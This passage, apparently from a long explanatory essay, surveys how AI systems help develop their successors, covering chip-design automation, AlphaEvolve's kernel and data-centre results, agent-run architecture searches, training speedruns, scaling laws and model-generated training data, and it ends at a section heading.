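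During the 1980s, logic synthesis automated the next step, choosing the logic gates, which are the circuits that compute "and", "or" and "not". IBM used it on chips for its mainframes, and Synopsys, founded in 1986, sold it to other chip designers. A designer describes what the chip should compute at each tick of its clock, in a language much like a programming language, and the program works out which gates to use and how to connect them. It is in effect a compiler that produces a circuit, and it uses some of the same rules as ordinary compilers. For example, it can replace "(not a) and (not b)", which takes three gates, with the equivalent "not (a or b)", which takes two.

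These tools made designers far more productive. The 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, an industry forecast, estimated that designing one reference chip for a handheld device cost about $15 million, and would have cost $342 million without the design methods introduced since 1993. The $342 million figure comes from a model, since nobody designed the chip the old way, but the saving would still be large if the figure were several times too high.

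They also made each generation of chips depend on the computers of the one before. A chip that has not been built can run only as a simulation, which has to run on existing chips. By the 1990s engineers could no longer go back to checking designs by hand, because one engineer spending a minute on each gate of a million-gate design would need about eight working years. But bigger chips also take more computing to simulate, so part of each new computer's extra speed only offset the extra work of designing its successor.

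Even so, the tools did not keep up with the growth in chip complexity. In the 1990s the American industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58 per cent a year, while the number one designer could handle was growing by only 21 per cent. At those rates, a company that designed every transistor afresh would have had to enlarge its team by about 30 per cent a year, or roughly 14-fold in a decade. Companies avoided some of this hiring by reusing old blocks of circuitry and filling space with memory, which is repetitive and easy to design.

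Computers have helped to build better computers for about half a century, and the gains have compounded without runaway growth. Sceptics about recursive improvement can fairly cite this record, since growth has stayed steady even though each generation of machines helps to make the next. People chose the goals throughout. They decided that a phone chip should save power and that GCC should spend longer compiling, and they picked which step to automate next.

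The record is weaker evidence about AI systems that also take over engineers' design choices. SPICE could test a circuit in minutes, but the engineer had to think of a better one, and these loops were slow in large part because such ideas were in short supply. They were also slow because each new generation of chips had to wait for factories that could print smaller shapes, however good the design software became.

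## Writing the training code and research infrastructure

Engineers can use better training code in their next run, whereas a new chip must first be manufactured. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

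This code affects the successor in three ways. One is by making training faster. If a run takes nine days instead of ten, the company can spend the tenth day training the same model on more data, which in effect gives the successor more compute.

Other code keeps training runs and clusters (large groups of connected chips) working. If this code fails and leaves a cluster of 10,000 chips idle for a day, it wastes $480,000 at $2 per chip per hour. A bug that corrupts the training data without stopping the run can do more damage, because the successor learns from the bad data and the problem may go unnoticed until testing.

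Researchers also need tools to start experiments, collect the results and compare models. A better plotting program, for example, can improve the successor only indirectly, by helping researchers run more experiments or draw better conclusions from them, so its effect is hard to measure.

### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is probably the best-documented case of a model speeding up the training of its successors. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

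1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to be the parent. It puts the parent into a prompt together with some other earlier programs and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the parent, usually as passages of code to find and replace.
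4. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and runs the evaluator on the result. Candidates that fail small, quick tests never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this search to natural selection, where the model supplies the mutations and the evaluator measures each program's fitness. The database also keeps some variety in its programs, because one that scores slightly worse now may contain an idea that leads to a better program. The 2025 version used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to try many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better suggestions. Neither model's weights change during the search.

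Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. On a search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), it did worse when it always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. It also did worse when it used only one small model, and the researchers report that it improves as the underlying model improves. The process could therefore become recursive, with a better Gemini making AlphaEvolve better at speeding up the training of the next Gemini.

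The evaluator guards against mistakes by AlphaEvolve's models, but it also restricts the system to problems that a machine can grade. Somebody has to turn a vague goal into a score, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would steer it towards valid solutions.

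### Gemini's kernels and Google's data centres

Multiplying matrices takes up much of the time in training a language model. The matrices are too large for a chip's fastest memory, so the code that multiplies them, called a kernel, cuts them into tiles and works on a few at a time. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Previously, engineers either ran a new search for every shape, which interrupted research, or wrote a general rule by hand, which could take months.

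Google's engineers had AlphaEvolve improve the rule that chooses tile sizes for one important kernel used to train Gemini. The evaluator timed each candidate rule on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The engineers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, then used half to guide the search and the other half to test whether the new rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. The rule changes only the tile sizes, not the mathematics, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but could not make its results incorrect.

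The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, gives the engineering time as weeks.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. To avoid stranding capacity like this, Borg gives a score to each machine that could run a job and picks the highest. AlphaEvolve's scoring rule is

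score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the fraction of its free memory. Suppose a job would take half of each on machine A, but 20 per cent of the free processor capacity and 80 per cent of the free memory on machine B. Machine A scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3, and machine B scores −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. Borg chooses A, which avoids leaving B with plenty of processor capacity and hardly any memory.

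This rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing resources across all of Google's data centres. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. Google chose it over a neural network trained for the same job partly because engineers could understand, debug and predict it. The recovered capacity helps a later Gemini only where it goes to training or experiments, and Google's data centres also run search, video and much else.

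In a third project, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-optimised code for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the transformer's attention mechanism. It made the kernel 32 per cent faster and the code around it 15 per cent faster. Human experts confirmed that the new version was correct for all possible inputs. The engineers had chosen a configuration for serving a finished model to users, so this speedup helps develop future models less directly than a cut in training time does.

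### The arithmetic of partial speed-ups

A 23 per cent faster kernel shortened training by only 1 per cent because the rest of the run took as long as before. If a part that takes a fraction p of the original time becomes s times as fast, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

1 − p + p/s

This is Amdahl's law. With s = 1.23 and a new total of 0.99, the equation gives p = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.053, so the kernel took about 5 per cent of the run. If "23 per cent" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23 per cent, its share was 4.3 per cent. Google's two figures are consistent with each other on either reading.

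The table shows how much of the total time different speed-ups save.

| Part's share of the run | 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 9.3 per cent | 25 per cent | 45 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 16.8 per cent | 45 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |

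Speeding up a part that takes 5 per cent of a training run can shorten the run by at most 5 per cent. Repeating the same improvement also saves less each time. After the first speed-up, Gemini's kernel took about 4.4 per cent of the shortened run, so making it another 23 per cent faster would save only about 0.8 per cent.

A 1 per cent saving is worth millions of dollars on a training run that costs hundreds of millions, but it is small compared with the usual pace of improvement in training methods. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight months, which is equivalent to a 1 per cent improvement about every three and a half days. That estimate measures reductions in the amount of arithmetic needed, whereas the kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, but both save compute.

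This route may yield more in future because small savings add up. Ten cuts of 1 per cent shorten a run by almost 10 per cent, and a system that needs days instead of months can work on kernels that no engineer would have had time for. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that measures how much time each kernel takes and uses Amdahl's law to work first on those where a speed-up would save the most. It rejects any new version that fails one of five stages of correctness checks.

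### Results since 2025

Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, describes the system of the same name as a core part of Google's infrastructure. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data. This job had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage.

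A compiler can copy a function's code into the functions that call it, and it needs a rule for when to do this. According to slides published by LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, AlphaEvolve took a day and a half to find a rule 5.23 per cent better than a human-written one at keeping programs small. On more than ten of Google's applications, its rule reduced program size by 8.79 per cent on average, about as much as a neural network trained for the purpose (8.52 per cent). AlphaEvolve improved the compiler's design, which recompiling a compiler with itself cannot do. However, smaller programs don't necessarily train models faster.

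The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the model's quality also improved. This gain is far bigger than Gemini's 1 per cent, most likely because Google's specialists had already tuned Gemini's code heavily and Klarna's code had more room for improvement.

Other companies have built similar systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes one at Meta that writes kernels for several kinds of AI chip. In one case study, most configurations ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as before and none ran slower, and development took hours instead of weeks. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a kernel-writing agent used in post-training the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. A program that works out tile sizes cut the running time of a common matrix multiplication kernel by 6.55 per cent. The agent can read the accuracy test for its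 kernels but can't edit it, so it can't get a wrong kernel through by changing the test.

Some of the largest speedups reported in this field have little to do with training speed. *Waypoint* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to find a quick way of choosing tile sizes for multiplication on ordinary processors. The new method is 18,851 times as fast as trying every option, but it speeds up only the choice of tile sizes. The paper estimates that the multiplication itself runs up to about 2 per cent slower than with the best tile sizes from the full search.

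### Agents that look after training runs

Much of the work of keeping a training run going is diagnosing failures, often with no score to optimise. An agent has to read logs, guess the cause and test that guess, as Claude did when it traced thousands of crashed jobs at Anthropic to one debugging flag.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that coding model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff used early versions to help train and deploy later ones:

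- Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns over the course of training and propose fixes. It also built applications that let them compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier models.
- Engineers used it to adapt the model's scaffold, to find bugs in how the scaffold presented information to the model, and to adjust the number of chips serving users when traffic surged.
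- One researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did in each turn of a conversation. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple programs that searched all the session logs for signs of progress, clarifying questions and satisfied or annoyed users, then reported the results.

In these examples, Codex kept training and deployment running and built tools for researchers, but it did not make the training code faster. OpenAI gives no figure for the time saved on the training run. The account comes from a product launch, where OpenAI had reason to choose its best examples. Several of the tasks served customers and could have helped only the next model, if any. The finished model scored 77.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 64.0 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the two were almost level at 56.8 and 56.4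 per cent. Neither comparison shows how the model would have performed without its own help.

By September 2026 OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* ("Anthropic publishes data on the automation of AI research"; 吕, 2026), the intern is weakest at deciding what to do, and people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours.

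吕 also describes an example from Anthropic in which a data pipeline, the series of programs that prepares data, fails overnight. An engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude finds the cause in the logs, writes and tests a repair, and deals with any new problems. It then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, reported that an agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model did most of the work of getting a related model running on Chinese-made AI chips within two weeks.

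Amdahl's law also limits how much compute this work can save. If failures waste a tenth of a cluster's time, an agent that prevents all of them saves only that tenth. The law measures only time, so it doesn't account for the benefit of fixing a bug that would have damaged the successor model.

### From more code to better models

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much code its models write. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. Before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

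Anthropic says the 80 per cent figure probably understates Claude's share, because the company can't trace the origin of every line and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from other automatic tools. Its leaders have estimated the share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The company says the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

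The two figures together suggest that Claude has mostly added to the code people would have written anyway, and replaced comparatively little of it. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the remaining code is still 1.6 times the 2024 amount. If Claude writes 90 per cent, the remainder is 0.8 times the 2024 amount.

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Fewer API errors help in developing a successor model only if Anthropic's researchers and agents depend on the same API.

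Long programs are not necessarily more useful than short ones. AlphaEvolve's Borg rule is seven lines of Python and recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, while a codebase can grow eightfold without any change that valuable. Code also has to be correct and easy for other engineers to build on. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now.

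Even if engineers really produced useful code eight times as fast, their work as a whole would speed up by less, because their other tasks would take as long as before (Amdahl's law). If writing code had taken 40 per cent of their working week, the same work would now take 1 − 0.4 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of a week, an overall speed-up of about 1.5 times. Human review of AI-written code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. It is harder for outsiders to establish how much faster AI development as a whole has become, not least because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluation organisation METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

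Anthropic's speed test is better evidence of skill than a count of lines of code, because the task stays the same and only working code counts. Claude's average speed-up on the test rose from about threefold to about 52-fold in under a year. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, though that figure doesn't show how far the person would get in a week. Anthropic considers the comparison between models, and between models and people, more informative than the number 52 itself.

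The test leaves out much of what makes large-scale training difficult. The model being trained is small, so the test doesn't measure how well Claude would handle a run in which thousands of machines exchange data and some break down. People also set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so a model could do very well on the test without being able to tell which training run would be worth speeding up.

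If a program ends up 52 times as fast, more than 98 per cent of its original running time was unnecessary. One good optimisation to code that a company already uses in its largest runs can probably achieve something closer to the 1 per cent saving on Gemini.

A chip can do only so many operations per second, which limits how fast a kernel can run. AutoKernel moves on to another kernel once the current one reaches 90 per cent of the chip's peak speed, since even a perfect version would then be only 1.11 times as fast. It also moves on after five failed attempts in a row, after two hours, or once it has doubled the kernel's speed. A better model may reach the chip's limit sooner, but it can't exceed that limit by rearranging the same arithmetic on the same chip.

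New chips and model designs create new opportunities to speed up kernels, because old kernels rarely suit them. Google wanted an automatic way to find tiling rules partly so that new hardware would get good kernels sooner. An AI that writes kernels quickly can therefore help with every generation, mainly by shortening the months in which expensive new chips run below their potential. Larger savings on a given chip require a network design or learning rule that needs less arithmetic.

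## Designing architectures and learning algorithms

A new architecture or learning algorithm is harder to check than a faster kernel, because it produces a different model rather than the same model sooner. An engineer can test a new kernel by comparing its output with the old kernel's, but the real test of a new architecture is to train a model with it and see how good the model is.

Researchers were automating this search before language models could write useful code. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained one network to propose designs for another, a method called neural architecture search. People chose the permitted components, and the program searched for good combinations. For language, Zoph and Le looked for better recurrent cells, the units of a network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer, which human researchers introduced in 2017, has no recurrent cells, so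 that search could not have found it. Even among recurrent designs, there was little improvement to find. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many variants of the LSTM, the standard recurrent network, bring little benefit.

### How an agent searches

A language model can propose any change that it can write as code. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built a simple system of this kind called autoresearch. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes how one agent used it to improve 630 lines of training code. The agent repeats four steps:

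1. It looks at the code and the results of earlier experiments, and proposes a change.
2. It edits the code and trains a small model for a fixed time.
3. It compares the new model's score with the best score so far.
4. It keeps the change if the score has improved, and otherwise discards it.

In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and kept 20 changes. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. The changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, some of them fixed oversights in Karpathy's code, such as a missing multiplier that had made the attention mechanism too diffuse.

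*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system that can run several trials at once. Every trial in a round starts from the same model, and the agent chooses a new best model only when all the trials have finished. Engineers can suggest directions to explore and rule out changes that would cause problems in deployment.

### Two searches for cheaper attention

A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the compute needed for attention. Linear attention instead summarises the earlier text in a fixed-size memory, which needs less compute but can lose details.

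*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better linear attention designs. Its language models propose designs, write the code, repair failed runs and analyse the results, using about 150 notes drawn from about 100 research papers. Each candidate's score gives equal weight to its loss (a measure of prediction error), its benchmark results and a language model's rating of the design. The baseline was DeltaNet, an existing linear attention design.

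| Stage | Parameters (roughly, weights) per model | Designs trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| Verification | 340 million | About 150 | 105 set a new best level for linear attention |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 5 | The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points |

The 0.97-point gain is in average accuracy over 14 benchmarks, which rose from 51.04 to 52.01 per cent. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, gained 0.34 points. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search, but only 0.29 on six new ones. They processed 18 to 32 per cent fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet. The final test gave every model the same amount of text, so part of their advantage might disappear if every model had the same computing time.

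A search from October 2026 controlled for compute more carefully. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) created 16 AI researchers from one model, GPT-6 Astra, by giving each copy a different scientific background, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. In each round, one researcher proposed a change, two reviewers examined it and another agent wrote the code. Every candidate received the same total training compute, so designs that needed more compute per token were trained on less text. The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a more recent design than DeltaNet.

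The team trained 63 candidates with 150 million parameters each over 80 rounds. The best candidate, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second, smaller memory to the one in GDN2. The new memory holds context that is useful whatever the model is looking up, and it learns from each error before the main memory does. The team then trained CFDN and GDN2 at 1.3 billion parameters.

| Test | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
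|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on Wikipedia text (perplexity; lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions (per cent correct) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts in a long text (per cent correct) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The scientific backgrounds seem to have helped. Without them, the search stopped improving after round 22, and its best design scored about half as well on the measure that guided the search. The comparison is between single runs, so luck may explain some of the difference. The choice of score also mattered. A search that rewarded only text prediction found a design that did much better on one prediction test but worse on the other three tests.

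### Learning rules and training contests

Automated search can also work without a language model. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL discovers rules for reinforcement learning. Agents learn to play games using the current rule, and the system calculates how to adjust the rule so that agents learn to score higher. Google DeepMind trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games. According to notes on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 beat the earlier hand-designed rules on those games and also worked in games it was not trained on, including NetHack. A version trained on more varied games did better. The discovered rule is a neural network, so engineers cannot read it as they can read Karpathy's 20 edits.

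Public contests let researchers compare agents with people. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. In one version, they may change only the learning algorithm and related settings, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins.

The AI company Prime Intellect let two agents work on that version for two weeks. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours of chip time. The best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and the agents borrowed heavily from methods that human contestants had published.

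Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. Most models tried similar ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests and removed changes that had stopped helping, while weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run or a bug they had introduced.

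Careful testing matters because the results are noisy. METR (2026) ran six agents on the main speedrun and found that two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had made no real progress, and their apparent gains were entirely noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR estimated that human experts need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of speed-up. On that estimate, the agents were better value than people only for budgets below a limit of at most about $3,000. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks a better scaffold would have wasted fewer experiments.

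### Predicting what will work at full size

A gain on a small model may shrink or reverse on a large one. With larger models, CFDN's advantage at finding facts fell from 4 percentage points to 0.4, while its slight disadvantage on common-sense questions became a lead of 1.9 points. Even these larger models were much smaller than commercial ones.

To predict such changes, researchers train each design at several small sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. A common form is

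loss = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are numbers fitted to the results. A larger b means that the design gains more from extra compute. If an old and a new design have the same E, the new one's compute multiplier is

multiplier = k × C^(1 − b_old/b_new)

where k is a constant. If the two values of b are equal, the exponent is zero and the new design saves the same proportion of compute at every size.

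If b is 0.09 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one, the exponent is 0.1, and a thousandfold increase in compute doubles the multiplier. If the values are swapped, the same increase cuts the multiplier by more than half. A new design that looks 1.5 times as efficient at a thousandth of the full compute would then have a multiplier of about 0.7 at full compute, making it less efficient than the old design.

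Such small differences in b are hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093 for their transformer, while a well-known earlier study that used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens obtained 0.154. Comparisons therefore need the same data and careful tuning of both designs. Contest rules can also help. For example, nanochat, Karpathy's small-model project, accepts only changes that should work across models of different depths.

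### How much past progress depended on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training efficiency doubled every eight months, which amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains had predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, so their benefits partly overlapped.

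They then compared LSTMs with transformers at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower loss, which takes more compute. Extending these trends to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives the following estimate.

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
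| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale. Together they account for 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in b, using data from hundreds of published models, and concluded that these changes contributed negligibly. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence on the transformer is more direct, since they trained both designs under controlled conditions and saw the gap widen. Their study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything else developed since 2023.

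If future progress also depends on scale, AI researchers might discover better algorithms before anyone has enough compute to benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until training compute catches up. But scale dependence can favour a company that already has a lot of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a better algorithm may then add much more capability at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one.

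### Why confirmation costs more than search

Suppose a company tests 100 changes at a thousandth of the cost of a full training run, then confirms the best five at a tenth of the full cost.

| Stage | Runs | Cost of each, in full runs | Total, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Confirmation | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Confirmation uses five times as much compute as the search. If a full run costs $100 million, the company spends $10 million on the search and $50 million on confirmation. An AI that produced the 100 ideas instantly would not reduce either amount, but the company would save $30 million if an AI could predict from the small runs which three of the five finalists would fail.

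Skipping confirmation would be risky, partly because small runs are noisy. If random variation in their results has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the best of 100 changes with no real effect will appear to bring a gain of about 2.5 per cent. This false gain grows as more ideas are tested.

ASI-Arch divided its 20,000 hours of chip time more evenly between exploratory runs and larger models. The exploratory runs took about half of the time, although there were 1,773 of them and only about 155 larger models. The final models were still far smaller than commercial ones, so a company that wanted to use the designs would have to confirm that they work at larger scale.

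### Small improvements and rare ideas

If progress consists mostly of small improvements, agents can already do much of the work. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in efficiency mostly to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs like the transformer. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to have swarms of agents tune small models and apply the best ideas to larger ones, with human help optional.

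The speedrun's history gives this view some support. METR (2026) sorted the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by how original their ideas were. The records made training 31 times as fast overall, and straightforward or moderately difficult changes contributed a speedup of about 21 times. If the gains multiply, the more original ideas contributed a speedup of only about 1.5 times.

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a single architecture change, from LSTM to transformer, accounts for 72 per cent of the progress they could explain. The two results are compatible because they concern different scales. A small improvement can win a contest for small models, while an idea whose benefit grows with compute can matter far more in a large model. The speedrun produced one candidate for such an idea, a learning algorithm called Muon, which developers later used to train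 the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Agents have shown little sign of finding ideas of this kind. When Prime Intellect required every proposal in one search to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. In ASI-Arch, a language model classified only 10 per cent of the design ideas as original, and 7 per cent of those in the 105 best designs. AI agents are credited in four speedrun records. METR rated none of their ideas as deep, but found the records similar to recent human entries. One agent noticed that the code ignored a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

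Large gains can come from correcting earlier work, without a strikingly new idea. Researchers found a better way to divide compute between model size and data by correcting an earlier scaling law, which was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. An agent with enough compute might well make a similar correction.

AI may still be capable of new ideas despite the lack of novelty in these experiments. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow that was constructed with AI. A proof can be checked without training anything, but an architecture that helps only at large scale may look worse than the baseline in every small test, and the search loop would then discard it. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the speedrun's format or the models' ability caused the shortage of new ideas. Someone also has to decide which unpromising results to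 test in a larger run, and Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem from verifying the result.

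## Training data produced by earlier models

Developers can improve the training text as well as the learning rule, and earlier models now write, select or correct much of that text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which a generator turns a small amount of real data into a large pool of artificial examples, a new model trains on them, and that model can become the next generator.

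### What the earlier model supplies

For pretraining, the earlier model mostly rewrites web pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes how an open Chinese model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rephrased pages under five different prompts. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only the highest-quality pages. Rephrasing the next grade down, in 110 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2025, produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Before releasing the dataset, NVIDIA used a language model to judge quality again and dropped about 10.6 per cent of the tokens. A model can also write new documents, such as textbook chapters, from little more than a topic.

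Earlier models write worked solutions for post-training, often with the reasoning included. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a set of 5.27 million examples, 51 per cent of which are mathematics and code from the models Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On selected problems, the model being trained makes ten attempts, and a teacher model corrects the wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, and often environments for an agent to act in, such as a simulated computer with files and tools. A model can write both. In R-Zero, a method that Chen and colleagues describe, two copies of one base model train together without any human-written tasks. One copy, the Challenger, writes problems that the other, the Solver, gets right only some of the time. Problems that the Solver always or never gets right are of little use, because all its attempts earn the same score and there are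 no better attempts to reinforce.

In distillation, a student model can learn from a teacher model's text or from its token probabilities. The text contains only the tokens the teacher chose, while the probabilities also show how likely it rated every alternative. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities at each token show where the student went wrong.

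### One documented recipe

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how the company combined all four products with human data in a model with 550 billion parameters:

1. NVIDIA gathered web pages, books of law, academic papers, Wikipedia and code, including 173 billion new tokens from the code-sharing site GitHub.
2. It graded the web pages and had models rephrase some of them. Filtered and rephrased web text made up about 49 per cent of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38 per cent in the second.
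3. It had models write questions and answers. For factual questions, a model picked an informative statement from a Wikipedia article, and Qwen3-30B-A3B turned the statement and its context into a question.
4. For exam-style questions, it checked the format, removed duplicates and applied filters suited to each task.
5. It trained on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety, then on 5 trillion chosen for quality.
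6. In post-training it used worked examples, then reinforcement learning in many environments, and finally on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers.

NVIDIA tested some of the new datasets by adding them to the last 100 billion tokens or so of a partly trained model.

| Data added | Test | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | 40.2 | 50.2 |
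| Legal texts and questions | LegalBench | 64.6 | 74.7 |
| Exam-style questions | GPQA (hard science) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| Exam-style questions | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Exam-style questions | Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

NVIDIA modelled the exam-style questions on the training portions of public benchmarks and excluded the test portions. Some of the gain may still come from practice with the format rather than from knowing more science.

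The benefit of synthetic data also depends on its proportion in the training mix. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Developers who already filter their web text should expect a smaller speedup, because the study used unfiltered web text. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse.

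They also found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better pretraining text. If that holds for today's models, replacing a small generator with a better one would do little to improve this text. Stronger models do help with worked solutions, because they can solve problems that weaker ones cannot.

### Can a model teach what it does not know?

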